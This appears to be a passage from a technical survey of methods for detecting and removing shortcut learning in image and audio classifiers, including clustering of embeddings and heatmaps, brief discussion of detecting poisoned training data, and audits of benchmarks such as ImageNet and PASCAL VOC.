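Chen and colleagues also clustered the raw pixels of handwritten digits to see how much the network contributed. With 10% of the digits marked, clustering the embeddings correctly sorted 99.97% of the digits into marked and unmarked, compared with 58.6% for the pixels. Calling every digit unmarked would have been right for 90%, so the pixel clusters corresponded very little to the marks. But when 33% of the digits were marked, clustering the pixels sorted 90.8% correctly, probably because the marked digits also had different shapes. Every marked digit labelled 0 was really a 9, and once there are enough nines among the zeros, an algorithm can separate them without using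 the mark.

A backdoor differs from a natural shortcut mainly in having wrong labels. In the toy model of the previous section, an ordinary negative review lies near m(negative), while a positive review with the signature lies near m(positive) + b. The distance between them includes both the difference between positive and negative reviews and the shift b caused by the signature. The shift also has to be large, because it must outweigh everything positive in the review. With a natural shortcut, the marked and unmarked examples both really belong to the class, so only b separates them.

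Chen and colleagues explain their success in a similar way, and one of their experiments supports that explanation. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and added marked 4s, 5s and 6s to it. The marked digits lay close to the ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another. The clustering was still 99.9% accurate. In later studies, poisoned data did not always separate from the rest.

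The retraining check also depends on the labels being wrong. Suppose a classifier uses both the names and the contents of files, and a cluster contains malicious files with random names. An auditor removes the cluster and trains a new network, which correctly classifies the removed files as malicious from their contents. The cluster would pass as legitimate, even if the original network relied entirely on the names.

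### GEORGE: finding subclasses that nobody labelled

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) covers the harder case where all the labels are correct. It introduces GEORGE, the method SPARE was compared with. GEORGE looks for groups within a class that the network classifies poorly, such as blond men in a collection where nearly all the blond people are women.

They start by arguing that if two groups have exactly the same distribution of embeddings, the final layer must make the same share of mistakes on both. Any gap in accuracy between the groups therefore requires a difference in their embeddings, and a larger gap requires a larger difference. This means a shortcut that causes many more errors on one group has to leave some trace in the embeddings. But the trace might only be a small shift that leaves the groups overlapping, which a clustering algorithm can easily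 miss.

GEORGE takes the penultimate-layer embeddings of each class, compresses them with UMAP and clusters them. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering algorithms often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. They therefore used the silhouette score to choose a number of clusters, split the data further to find small groups, and filtered out the extra clusters that seemed spurious. They then trained a new network with GroupDRO, using the clusters as groups.

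For each group that the original network classified poorly, the researchers looked for the best-matching cluster. The table gives the levels that this cluster reached in every run, or in 80% of runs for the digit 8. The digit task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 after they removed 95% of the 8s.

| Group | Share of its class | Share of the cluster that belongs to the group | Share of the group that is in the cluster |
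|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |

The clusters contained most of each group, but also many images from outside it. If 14% of a cluster are men, a person who looks at 20 random images from it will see about three men and 17 women, and might well not notice anything unusual. The cluster would also contain more than a third of all the blond people in the data.

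Even such mixed clusters can serve as a warning. The original network was 95.7% accurate on the celebrity photos overall, but only 56.7% accurate on its worst cluster and 40.3% on the worst group. On Waterbirds, it was 97.3% accurate overall, 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the worst group. In both cases, accuracy on the worst cluster was higher than on the worst group, but it was a much better estimate than overall accuracy, and measuring it required no group labels.

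Training on the clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, from 40.3% to 53.7% on the celebrity photos and from 93.9% to 95.7% on the digits. With the true group labels, GroupDRO reached 89.3% on the celebrity photos and 96.8% on the digits, which suggests that poor clusters were the main obstacle on the celebrity photos. Sohoni and colleagues confirmed this by clustering the embeddings of a different network, trained on a very large image collection. Blond men now made up 93% of the best cluster, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%.

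An auditor should be careful when using embeddings from another network, because they can reveal groups in the data but can't show which features the audited classifier uses. They also gave worse results than the classifier's own embeddings on the other datasets.

The most interesting results come from photographs of skin lesions, because nobody planted the shortcut in them. About half of the benign lesions have a brightly coloured patch beside them, which makes them easy to classify. GEORGE separated the benign images with a patch from those without. In 70% of runs it also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the benign images that had patches, and 0.875 when the only benign images were the biopsied ones.

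Here the clusters revealed a problem that retraining did not solve. After training with GEORGE's clusters, the AUC was 0.912 on images without patches and 0.876 on the biopsied lesions. Training with the true group labels gave 0.923 and 0.875, so better clusters would not have helped with the biopsied lesions either. These lesions were also harder for doctors to diagnose, so the classifier's lower AUC on them may have little to do with a shortcut.

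GEORGE doesn't show what the members of a cluster have in common. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a paper on text classifiers, calls GEORGE's cluster labels "opaque numeric indices", and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that such groups may mean little to clinicians. The missing description doesn't matter much for retraining, but an auditor needs to know what the shortcut is.

### Tags, bandages and watermarks

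The system that Kuhn and colleagues built adds descriptions in words. They began with a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet, and trained it further on three tasks, each with one known shortcut:

- Skin lesions, benign or malignant. Half of the 2,000 benign training images had coloured bandages. The researchers edited bandages into 10 of the 2,000 malignant ones.
- Knee X-rays, healthy or arthritic, with the tags described earlier.
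- Cartons or storage chests, from ImageNet. Many of the carton photographs have watermarks in Chinese characters, and the photographs of chests have none.

The 50 dimensions of the compressed embeddings were principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. On skin lesions, worst-group accuracy was 56.7% with three clusters and 61.0% with two, the number chosen.

#### Choosing a cluster automatically

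A person can decide which of the two clusters reflects a shortcut, but Kuhn and colleagues also devised an automatic rule, which they used in all their experiments. It combines homogeneity with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a network gives an outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). The score is near 0 for confident correct predictions and near 1 for confident wrong ones.

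If a cluster consists of images with a shortcut, most of them should belong to one class, and the network should classify those confidently and correctly. The few images from the other class should also have the mark, so the network should classify them confidently and wrongly. The rule therefore selects the cluster with the highest value of

homogeneity + e^(−B₁) + (1 − e^(−B₂))

where B₁ is the Brier score for the cluster's majority class and B₂ is the score for the other class.

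For example, the knee X-ray validation set had 200 images of each class, so about 100 healthy knees and 5 arthritic ones had tags. Suppose one cluster contains exactly these 105 images, and the network gives each of them a 95% probability of being healthy. The cluster's homogeneity is 0.72, B₁ is 0.05² = 0.0025, and B₂ is 0.95² ≈ 0.90. The total is 0.72 + 1.00 + 0.59 = 2.31. The other cluster has 195 arthritic knees and 100 healthy ones, so its homogeneity is only 0.08. If the network gives the arthritic knees an 80% probability of arthritis and the healthy ones 30%, this cluster's total is 0.08 + 0.96 + 0.09 = 1.13, so the rule selects the cluster with the tags.

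B₂ can depend on very few images. The skin-lesion validation set was a tenth the size of the training set and had a similar composition, so it probably contained about one malignant lesion with a bandage. The rule also always selects one of the two clusters, even if the network has learned no shortcut.

#### Describing and removing the shortcut

Kuhn and colleagues then look for the image parts that distinguish the clusters. A vision transformer calculates a list of numbers, called a key, for each patch of an image. The key helps determine how other patches use that patch's information. From the 20 images nearest each cluster's centre, the system selects the 200 patches whose keys are furthest from those in the other cluster. One AI model captions these patches, and a language model condenses the captions into a sentence about a possible shortcut. For the knee images, one sentence mentioned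 the letters "L" and "R" and the number "14".

To remove the shortcut, the system deletes patches that resemble the selected ones, then retrains the network's final layer on the rest of the images. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Clustering accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, original network | After deleting patches | After retraining as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
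| Skin lesions | 76.0 | 51.7 | 61.0 | 74.7 |
| Knee X-rays | 100.0 | 37.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Cartons and chests | 91.6 | 69.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The improvements are large, and average accuracy also rose on all three datasets, by 2.5 to 4.5 points. The best of three established methods that rely on group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.3% on the lesions, 47.7% on the knees and 80.3% on the cartons and chests.

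The knee results are also strong evidence that clustering had found something the network used. Deleting the patches, without changing the network, more than doubled its accuracy on tagged arthritic knees. The system deleted at least one patch from every tagged X-ray and none from the untagged ones. For the other two datasets, more of the improvement came from retraining, so it is harder to tell how much the network had relied on the deleted patches.

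If the clustering accuracy of 76% for skin lesions measures how well the clusters matched the presence of a bandage, it is barely better than the score of about 75% from treating every image as one without a bandage, because only a quarter of the images had one. The system seems to have worked anyway because it used only the images closest to the centres of the clusters. When Kuhn and colleagues inspected 200 of the selected lesion patches by hand, all the patches from the shortcut cluster showed the bandage. An auditor may therefore be able to learn a lot from the images near the centre of a cluster, even if many images farther out are in the wrong cluster.

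#### Could people recognise the shortcut?

To test the descriptions, fifty people read about each dataset's task and saw three sentences, written by three different language models, but no images. They then picked the sentence that most likely described a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time on average. Guessing would have given 51.3%, because more than one of the sentences was often correct.

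This is a good result for people who had never seen the data, and Kuhn and colleagues argue that experts who could also look at the images would do better. But the participants had an easier task than an auditor would. They saw only sentences about the cluster that the automatic rule had selected, and they did not have to decide whether there was a shortcut. The researchers had also checked that the options always included a correct answer.

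The language models weren't good at deciding this either. The prompt said the user was looking for shortcuts and asked for at least one, and the models found candidates in the wrong clusters too. For the knees, one model suggested that a recurring pattern of bones might be a shortcut. For the skin lesions, it suggested "focusing on skin textures and features", although dermatologists look at roughly the same things to make a diagnosis.

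#### Trouble with celebrities

The method had difficulties with the celebrity photos of CelebA. The selected patches showed the colour of clothes, jewellery, neckties and shirt collars instead of gender, the shortcut that researchers usually study in this dataset. Kuhn and colleagues used CelebA's own labels to confirm that many of these features were correlated with the classes. When they suppressed one of these features, the network used another.

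The vision transformer also had little gender bias to detect. Its worst-group accuracy was above 90% before any correction, compared with about 40% for the older type of network that Sohoni and colleagues used. So even a well-known benchmark shortcut isn't a reliable test of a detection method, because not every network learns it. Two clusters are also too few to separate five or six overlapping marks from one another.

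### Colour patches on cats and dogs

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) clusters a network's representations at several layers instead of one. Each image gets a cluster number at each of these layers, and the sequence of numbers is its path. The network should have processed images with the same path in similar ways.

One experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. In 90% of cases, a red patch was added to the cats and a blue one to the dogs. A small network trained on these images was 96.5% accurate on test images made the same way, but only 54% accurate when the patch colours were random, so it had learned almost nothing about the animals.

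They then clustered the representations in four of its layers, with two clusters in each of the first three layers and three in the last layer, which produces the class scores. Three paths covered nearly all of the 10,000 images.

| Path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 4 other |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 416 | 431 | A mixture of colours |

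At least 50 of the 52 cats on the first path in this table had blue patches, and the network grouped them with the dogs. The animals with unusual colours, on the third path, are about half cats and half dogs, so the network did not separate cats from dogs without a red or blue patch. If it had recognised the animals, it should have grouped the cats on both paths with the other cats.

The results depended heavily on the number of clusters. In the first three layers, the images with unusual colours share a cluster with the red-patched cats. An auditor who clustered only the penultimate layer, with k = 2, would have found a group of 5,419 images, 91% of them cats and 84% with red patches. The auditor would probably still have suspected the red patches, but would have missed the group that most clearly shows what the network does without them. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose three clusters for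 the last layer after trying several numbers and noticing a third group that fitted neither colour.

The reported purity, the average share of a path's images that belong to its largest class, also fell from 0.96 to 0.54 when the colours were random. This adds little to the drop in accuracy from 96.5% to 54%. The last layer in the path holds the class scores, so purity there will largely follow accuracy.

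### Separating features without clustering

A clustering algorithm such as k-means puts each image in exactly one group, although an image can have several marks. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Fomin used to obtain interpretable features, avoids this restriction because several of its features can be active for the same image. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, which Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues presented at a conference in April 2026, describes a way to remove shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder.

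Their autoencoder turns a penultimate-layer embedding x into a longer list of numbers h, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Training minimises

average of |x − reconstruction|² + λ × average of the sum of |h|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises large values in h, so that only a few of its units are active for any given image. Ideally, each unit then responds to one recognisable feature, such as a bandage.

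Ahsan and colleagues took a small number of images labeled for both class and shortcut, and calculated the correlation between each unit's activity and the presence of the shortcut. They used equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut, so that a unit that detects malignant lesions would not correlate with bandages just because bandages are more common on benign ones. They then set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstructed the embeddings, and passed them to the unchanged final layer.

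The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, with 25 labelled images per group. ResNet50 and AlexNet are image networks, and AlexNet is older and simpler. DFR retrains the final layer on the same labelled images.

| Dataset and network | Original | DFR | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 20.6 | 74.9 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 47.0 | 52.8 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 78.4 | 83.3 |
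| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 58.4 | 41.2 |

For ResNet50 on skin lesions, worst-group accuracy more than doubled. It was still 74.3% with only 50 labelled images, all benign, which is useful because malignant lesions with bandages are rare. The results for AlexNet were weaker, and with 200 labelled images per group, DFR did better than the autoencoder on both datasets. A shortcut may be easier to isolate in some networks than in others.

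The method can't discover a shortcut, because someone has to know what it is and label it first. But it could be useful after a cluster audit. Once an auditor has spotted bandages in a cluster, labelling 50 images takes little time. If muting the units for bandages then changes the classifications, the network was probably using the bandages. The features might also help with data such as CelebA, where many marks overlap, but Ahsan and colleagues did not test this.

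### From planted to natural shortcuts

Experimenters usually plant a mark that a network will learn easily and that varies little between examples, such as a red square or an unusual word. Natural marks vary more, and a network may ignore them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, studied natural marks using sounds that occur together in real recordings. They trained one classifier on five classes of clips, in which every applause clip contained laughter and no other clip did, and then tested it on applause with and without laughter.

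Instead of clustering embeddings, their system finds the moments in a clip that most influence the classification, has six audio models describe them, and uses a language model to extract recurring concepts. It keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models support it. Recall in the table is the average of two values, the recall for the target sound and the recall for all other classes combined.

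| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | "Laughter" |
| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | "Male speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | "Speaking" |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The dog classifier did not learn to rely on the ticking clock, although the clock was in every dog clip and in no others, perhaps because barking is easier to recognise than ticking. The researchers knew this from comparing the two test sets. If they had assumed that the classifier must have learned such a perfect clue, they would have counted it as a failure of their method that it did not find the clock.

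The same is true of text classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava examined ten surface patterns that predicted the label in a collection of sentence pairs, such as negative words in pairs whose sentences contradict each other. They edited the patterns out while keeping the meaning, and they found that the language model BERT had relied on nine of them and the similar model RoBERTa on only six.

The classifier clearly relied on the wind in the bird recordings, but the description "continuous sound" is so vague that an auditor would have to listen to the clips to work out what it meant. Planted marks are usually easy to name, so experiments with them may make clusters look easier to interpret than they are.

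Real data also contain marks that nobody has thought about. When Bolaños and colleagues trained a classifier on applause without laughter, their system returned "crowd noise". Of the 30 clips they checked, 21 had labels related to crowds. They regard this as an unexpected shortcut, but they did not test the classifier on applause without a crowd. Kroeger and Bindschaedler found that one path in a hair-colour classifier consisted of grey-haired men in suits, and concluded that the suits had very likely influenced the network. They may be right, but they didn't edit the suits out to check, whereas with the cats and dogs they could check by changing the colours.

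Most of the planted shortcuts also had exceptions, such as arthritic knees with a tag. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) notes that medical data combined from several institutions may have no exceptions if each institution has its own equipment and contributes patients of only one class. Then the check on exceptions that worked so well for cats and dogs isn't available, and neither is Kuhn and colleagues' B₂.

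A method that finds one planted shortcut may miss another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. They attribute such differences to how often the shortcut accompanies the class, how easy the shortcut is to learn and how hard the real task is. They did not compare methods for detecting shortcuts, but the theory in the previous section suggests that the same three factors affect whether a cluster forms.

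Most of these experiments measured how often a method detects an existing shortcut, but few measured how often it reports a shortcut in data that has none. Chen and colleagues did, by also running their checks on untouched versions of the same classes. Auditors of real data need both rates because they don't know in advance whether a shortcut exists.

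## Audits of existing image and sound datasets

Researchers have also searched ordinary datasets for shortcuts that nobody planted. They have no list of known shortcuts to check their findings against, so they need another way to show that a network relies on what they found. Some of these audits group embeddings, while others group heatmaps of the parts of each image that influenced the network. One looks for directions in the embeddings, and another groups written descriptions of sounds.

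### Clustering heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) and applied it to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The two classifiers compared were a neural network pretrained on ImageNet and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that computes statistics about edges and textures in several areas of the picture. For horses, the network's average precision was 81.6% and the older model's was 80.5%, so the test gave almost no reason to prefer either.

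SpRAy examines one class at a time:

1. Make a heatmap for each image. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class score and works backwards through the model. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, they get 4 and 2. The shares that reach the pixels add up to the score.
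2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the analysis and leaves fewer dimensions to compare.
3. Group the heatmaps with spectral clustering, which links each heatmap to similar ones and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalue gap to choose the number of clusters.
5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each cluster.

The eigenvalues in step 4 come from the matrix

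L = I − D⁻¹S

where S holds the similarity of every pair of heatmaps, D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others, and I is the identity matrix. If the heatmaps form k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. If the groups have weak links, k eigenvalues are close to zero and the next one is clearly larger.

Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.01 between heatmaps from different pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.04, 1.98 and 1.98, and the jump after the second suggests two clusters.

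For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse photographs formed four clusters. In one, the classifier focused on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other things found at riding events. In the other two, it focused on a source tag, a small piece of text near the bottom of the picture. One contained upright photographs and the other wide ones. The tag probably formed two clusters because a heatmap records position, and resizing moves the tag to different places in pictures of different shapes.

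About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network's predictions. These edits are good evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, but they don't show how much of its 80.5% score depended on it.

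The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so finding it again was a check on SpRAy. Their aeroplane result was new. The neural network needed square pictures, so the training program filled the empty space by repeating the edge pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue stripes, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Large gaps between the eigenvalues led them to the aeroplane class, and changing how they filled the space strongly affected the network's output.

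### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading the eigenvalues by hand is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each class a score. They clustered the class's heatmaps in several ways, measured how far apart the clusters were relative to the spread within them, and averaged this measure over all the clusterings. An auditor can then start with the classes whose heatmaps separate most clearly.

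This led them to several suspicious clusters:

- Photographs of garbage trucks with the same watermark.
- Photographs of stoles on mannequins, where the network responded to the mannequin's head.
- Cartons with a watermark in Chinese characters, the same shortcut that Kuhn and colleagues later used in their experiments.
- Laptops drawn by computer from the same angle, with different patterns on the lid.
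- Mountain bikes in pictures with a grey border and a watermark.

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues looked by hand for suspected shortcuts in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good predictor of a suspected shortcut. In the other two sets, the score predicted no better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained suspected shortcuts, so a low score doesn't rule one out. The check relied on the researchers' own judgement, so any shortcut they couldn't recognise counted as absent.

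A high score isn't proof of a shortcut either. For swimming trunks, the two clusters that contributed most to the score showed good examples of swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare chests, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't be enough to identify them.

Anders and colleagues also added some of the suspected marks to every validation image. Accuracy fell sharply when they added a jigsaw pattern, but the garbage-truck watermark had little effect, even though it had formed a distinct cluster and the heatmaps highlighted it. A network may give a mark some weight when the image also shows a truck, but not enough to outweigh the other features of an image that shows something else.

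Only one SpRAy experiment could be checked against known answers, because its shortcut, colour, was planted. The experiment used ten versions of a set of handwritten digits, each with about 20% of the examples of one digit coloured. SpRAy clearly separated coloured from white digits in six versions. In the version with coloured 8s, it showed no sign of the shortcut, even though the network often mistook other coloured digits for 8s.

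### Directions instead of clusters

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) decomposed the penultimate-layer embeddings of each class into directions. Like the features of a sparse autoencoder, these directions can detect several marks in the same photograph.

They first multiplied each number in an embedding by the weight that the final layer gives it for the class in question. They then calculated the principal components of these weighted embeddings within the class. This makes it possible to write the class score of an image x as

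score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

where each α is the contribution of one component. Like BEE, the method uses the final layer's weights, so it measures what a direction adds to the score and not merely whether the network represents it.

One component for hummingbirds corresponded to bird feeders. In the four training photographs where it was strongest, it added between 5.6 and 7.5 to the hummingbird score. In five random hummingbird photographs, its contribution was between −1.0 and 2.2. About 15% of the class's training photographs showed a feeder, and another 15% showed part of one.

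The embeddings had 2,048 dimensions, too many to inspect for every class. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it to make the component as strong as possible. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. Generating the images required a network trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input, because they would otherwise have looked like noise.

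A machine-learning researcher then looked at the ten components for each class. For each component, the researcher saw the generated image, the five training photographs where the component was strongest, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the five photographs consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features in 230 classes remained.

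A feature counts as harmful here if it is enough to produce the class prediction when the class object is absent. To test this, the researchers searched 9 million photographs for ones showing the feature without the object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird, and collected 75 for each of 100 features. Four classifiers labeled some feeders as hummingbirds even when bees were on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

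They used the 7,500 pictures to compare classifiers. A good classifier should, for example, give real hummingbirds a higher hummingbird probability than it gives empty feeders, so they calculated the AUC for this kind of comparison and averaged it over the 100 features. The network used in the search scored 0.630. Higher test accuracy did not always mean a higher average AUC. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L had a higher test accuracy than ViT-B (84.8% against 81.1%) but a lower average AUC (0.803 against 0.850).

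The researchers kept only pictures that at least two of four chosen classifiers had got wrong. A smaller version of ConvNeXt was among the four, which may have put ConvNeXt-L at a disadvantage. Because of this selection, the results can't show how often classifiers mistake an ordinary picture of a feeder for a hummingbird. The evidence for the other 222 features comes from the generated images and the labellers' judgement. Still, real photographs without the object are stronger evidence than a cluster or a heatmap, and they avoid the unnatural appearance of edited pictures.

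### SpRAy on small datasets

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a much harder test of SpRAy. Four of their five datasets had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and they planted only two of the five shortcuts. They used the follicle dataset unaltered. For the other four, the table gives results for the versions in which the shortcut matched the class in 98% of the images of each class. The accuracies are averages over the four combinations of class and shortcut.

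| Task | Shortcut | Origin | SpRAy's suspected exceptions that were real, by class | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy with the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | Planted | 100% and 82% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | Planted | 20% and 58% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender | Natural, strengthened by selecting images | No usable clusters | 72.7% | 79.1% |
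| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour tint | Natural, strengthened by selecting images | No usable clusters in one class, 73% in the other | 55.3% | 81.3% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | Natural | 76% and 63% | 72.5% | 83.9% |

SpRAy worked well only when the shortcut was the brightness of the whole background. In one class of the smiling dataset, it flagged 30 images as exceptions, but only 6 of the 10 real exceptions were among them. Watermarks had been easy to find in earlier work, but here every image had one and only its strength varied.

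When SpRAy missed the shortcut Delzer and Bender were looking for, it sometimes grouped the images by another feature. It grouped the hair-colour images by background colour, and it put a few tissue images with a black bar across them in their own group. All the images with bars belonged to one class, so the bars could have been a real shortcut that arose by chance when Delzer and Bender selected the images. They had no labels for the bars and didn't investigate them further.

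The most consistent correction method was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which had the highest average accuracy in six of nine tests. It changes each image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has also changed. If only the background changed, for example, the altered image keeps its original label and is added to the training data as an exception to the shortcut. No one needs to label the shortcut. However, the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have. A human expert could replace it but would have to judge many images.

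CFKD did not help on a second version of the tissue data, in which the tint was a reliable clue to only one class. DFR did best there, raising accuracy from 75.4% to 81.8%. On most other datasets, DFR had only eight training images for each combination of class and shortcut. The network usually classified these images perfectly already, so DFR could learn little from them.

Errors in SpRAy's labels also carried over into the corrections. RR-ClArC, a method that penalises a network for responding to the shortcut's direction in its internal representations, raised accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. Delzer and Bender trained only one original network for each dataset version, so small differences between the methods may not mean much.

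### Shortcuts that nobody can see

Some shortcuts are not visible to a person looking at the image. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., August 2026) examines traces of how an image was taken and processed, such as the camera model and the strength of JPEG compression. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so traces of the lens could help a network recognise the subject.

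They trained a linear classifier to predict the compression or camera from the embeddings, rather than clustering them. They also classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours in the embeddings, under two conditions. In the first, photographs of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In the second, they reversed this. If compression didn't affect the embeddings, accuracy would be the same in both conditions, so the difference shows how much compression interferes with classification.

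The natural association between compression and class in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0.067 in a larger version of ImageNet, and networks trained on that version were more sensitive to compression. But the two sets of networks differed in other ways, so Stojnić and colleagues also introduced the shortcut deliberately. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varied how often images in the class had the assigned setting.

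As the rule became stricter, the networks became more sensitive to compression. Their accuracy rose on test images compressed according to the same rule and fell on the original test images once the association was strong. Weak associations caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, so the association that occurs naturally in ImageNet may do little harm on its own. The networks also became better at recognising the make of camera, which the rule didn't involve.

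An auditor looking at a cluster of heavily compressed images might notice only that they all show kitchens, for example, and miss the compression. Comparing the files' compression settings and camera data across clusters would add little work to an audit, at least where the files still contain this information.

### Grouping explanations of sounds

The September 2026 audio study by Bolaños and colleagues puts explanations into words before grouping them. Their system divides each clip into tenth-of-a-second pieces, silences different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes. A simpler model trained on these results estimates how much each piece matters. Audio models then describe the most influential 10% of the clip, with the rest silenced, and a language model groups the descriptions.

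The researchers created the shortcuts by choosing which real recordings to include. They also trained matching classifiers on clips without the accompanying sound. "Laughter", "male speech" and "speaking" appeared in the descriptions only when the training clips contained those sounds, so the language model was probably not just listing what usually accompanies applause, cars or water.

Some descriptions were artifacts of the method, and an auditor who took them at face value would look for shortcuts that weren't there. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the system returned "beep", probably because half the clips contained music, which sounds like a beep when it is cut into very short pieces. It also returned "explosion", which was applause that it had mislabeled.

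Cutting a clip by time also can't separate sounds that overlap. Wind often continues during birdsong, so the most influential moments may contain both. This may partly explain why the system described the wind only as a "continuous sound".

### Heatmaps or embeddings

Heatmaps have a similar problem with cues that cover the whole image, such as a tint or a change in brightness, because these affect the object's pixels too. A heatmap that highlights a face also doesn't show whether the network is responding to gender, age or make-up. The same mark in two places can produce two clusters, as happened with the source tags.

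Heatmaps are much easier to use than embeddings for finding a small mark in a fixed place. A cluster of tagged horse photographs in an embedding would look like a collection of horses, and a reader could easily overlook the text at the bottom, which heatmaps highlight. Heatmaps are also computed from the class score, whereas an embedding may contain information that has little influence on the classification.

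Embeddings can reflect any cue the network has encoded, including compression, which heatmaps would reveal poorly. But embeddings don't show what the cue is. Neuhaus and colleagues needed generated images, example photographs and heatmaps to identify what their directions represented. It therefore makes sense to combine embeddings with heatmaps, as SPARE's developers did with the green leaves.

Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to 25% of the airplanes in a set of photographs and looked for outliers along the direction in which the network's internal representations varied most. The AUC for detecting the patched airplanes was about 0.5, no better than guessing, which seems to count against embeddings. When they instead put the patch on other objects and labelled them "airplane", the AUC was 1.0.

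This confirms that correctly labelled shortcuts are harder to find than backdoors, but it is weak evidence against cluster audits. In the toy model from the theory section, a patch on 25% of a class adds 0.19|b|² to the variance. Differences between kinds of airplane could easily add more, but the patch could still form a cluster along another direction. The network may also not have used the patch, since airplanes are recognisable without it. Anders and colleagues tested SpRAy on the coloured digits instead, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

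Auditors can also make heatmaps of a network's internal units instead of the pixels, which can separate cues that overlap in the picture. Laptops and mountain bikes separated best in the pixel heatmaps, but swimming trunks separated best at an intermediate layer. Delzer and Bender likewise got their clearest results for background brightness from a middle layer, and usually used one of the last layers for more complicated shortcuts. People can't read heatmaps of internal units directly, so they again have to look for what the images in a cluster have in common.

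### How many shortcuts do these audits miss?

Nobody knows how many shortcuts these audits miss, because there is no complete list of the shortcuts in ImageNet or any other large natural dataset. The source tags in PASCAL VOC went unnoticed for almost a decade, and a manual inspection of the heatmaps did not catch the blue stripes. Neuhaus and colleagues compared their results with an earlier search of ImageNet that examined single units instead of directions. The earlier search used a looser standard and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it missed the bird feeders, as well as graffiti on freight cars and eucalyptus around koalas.

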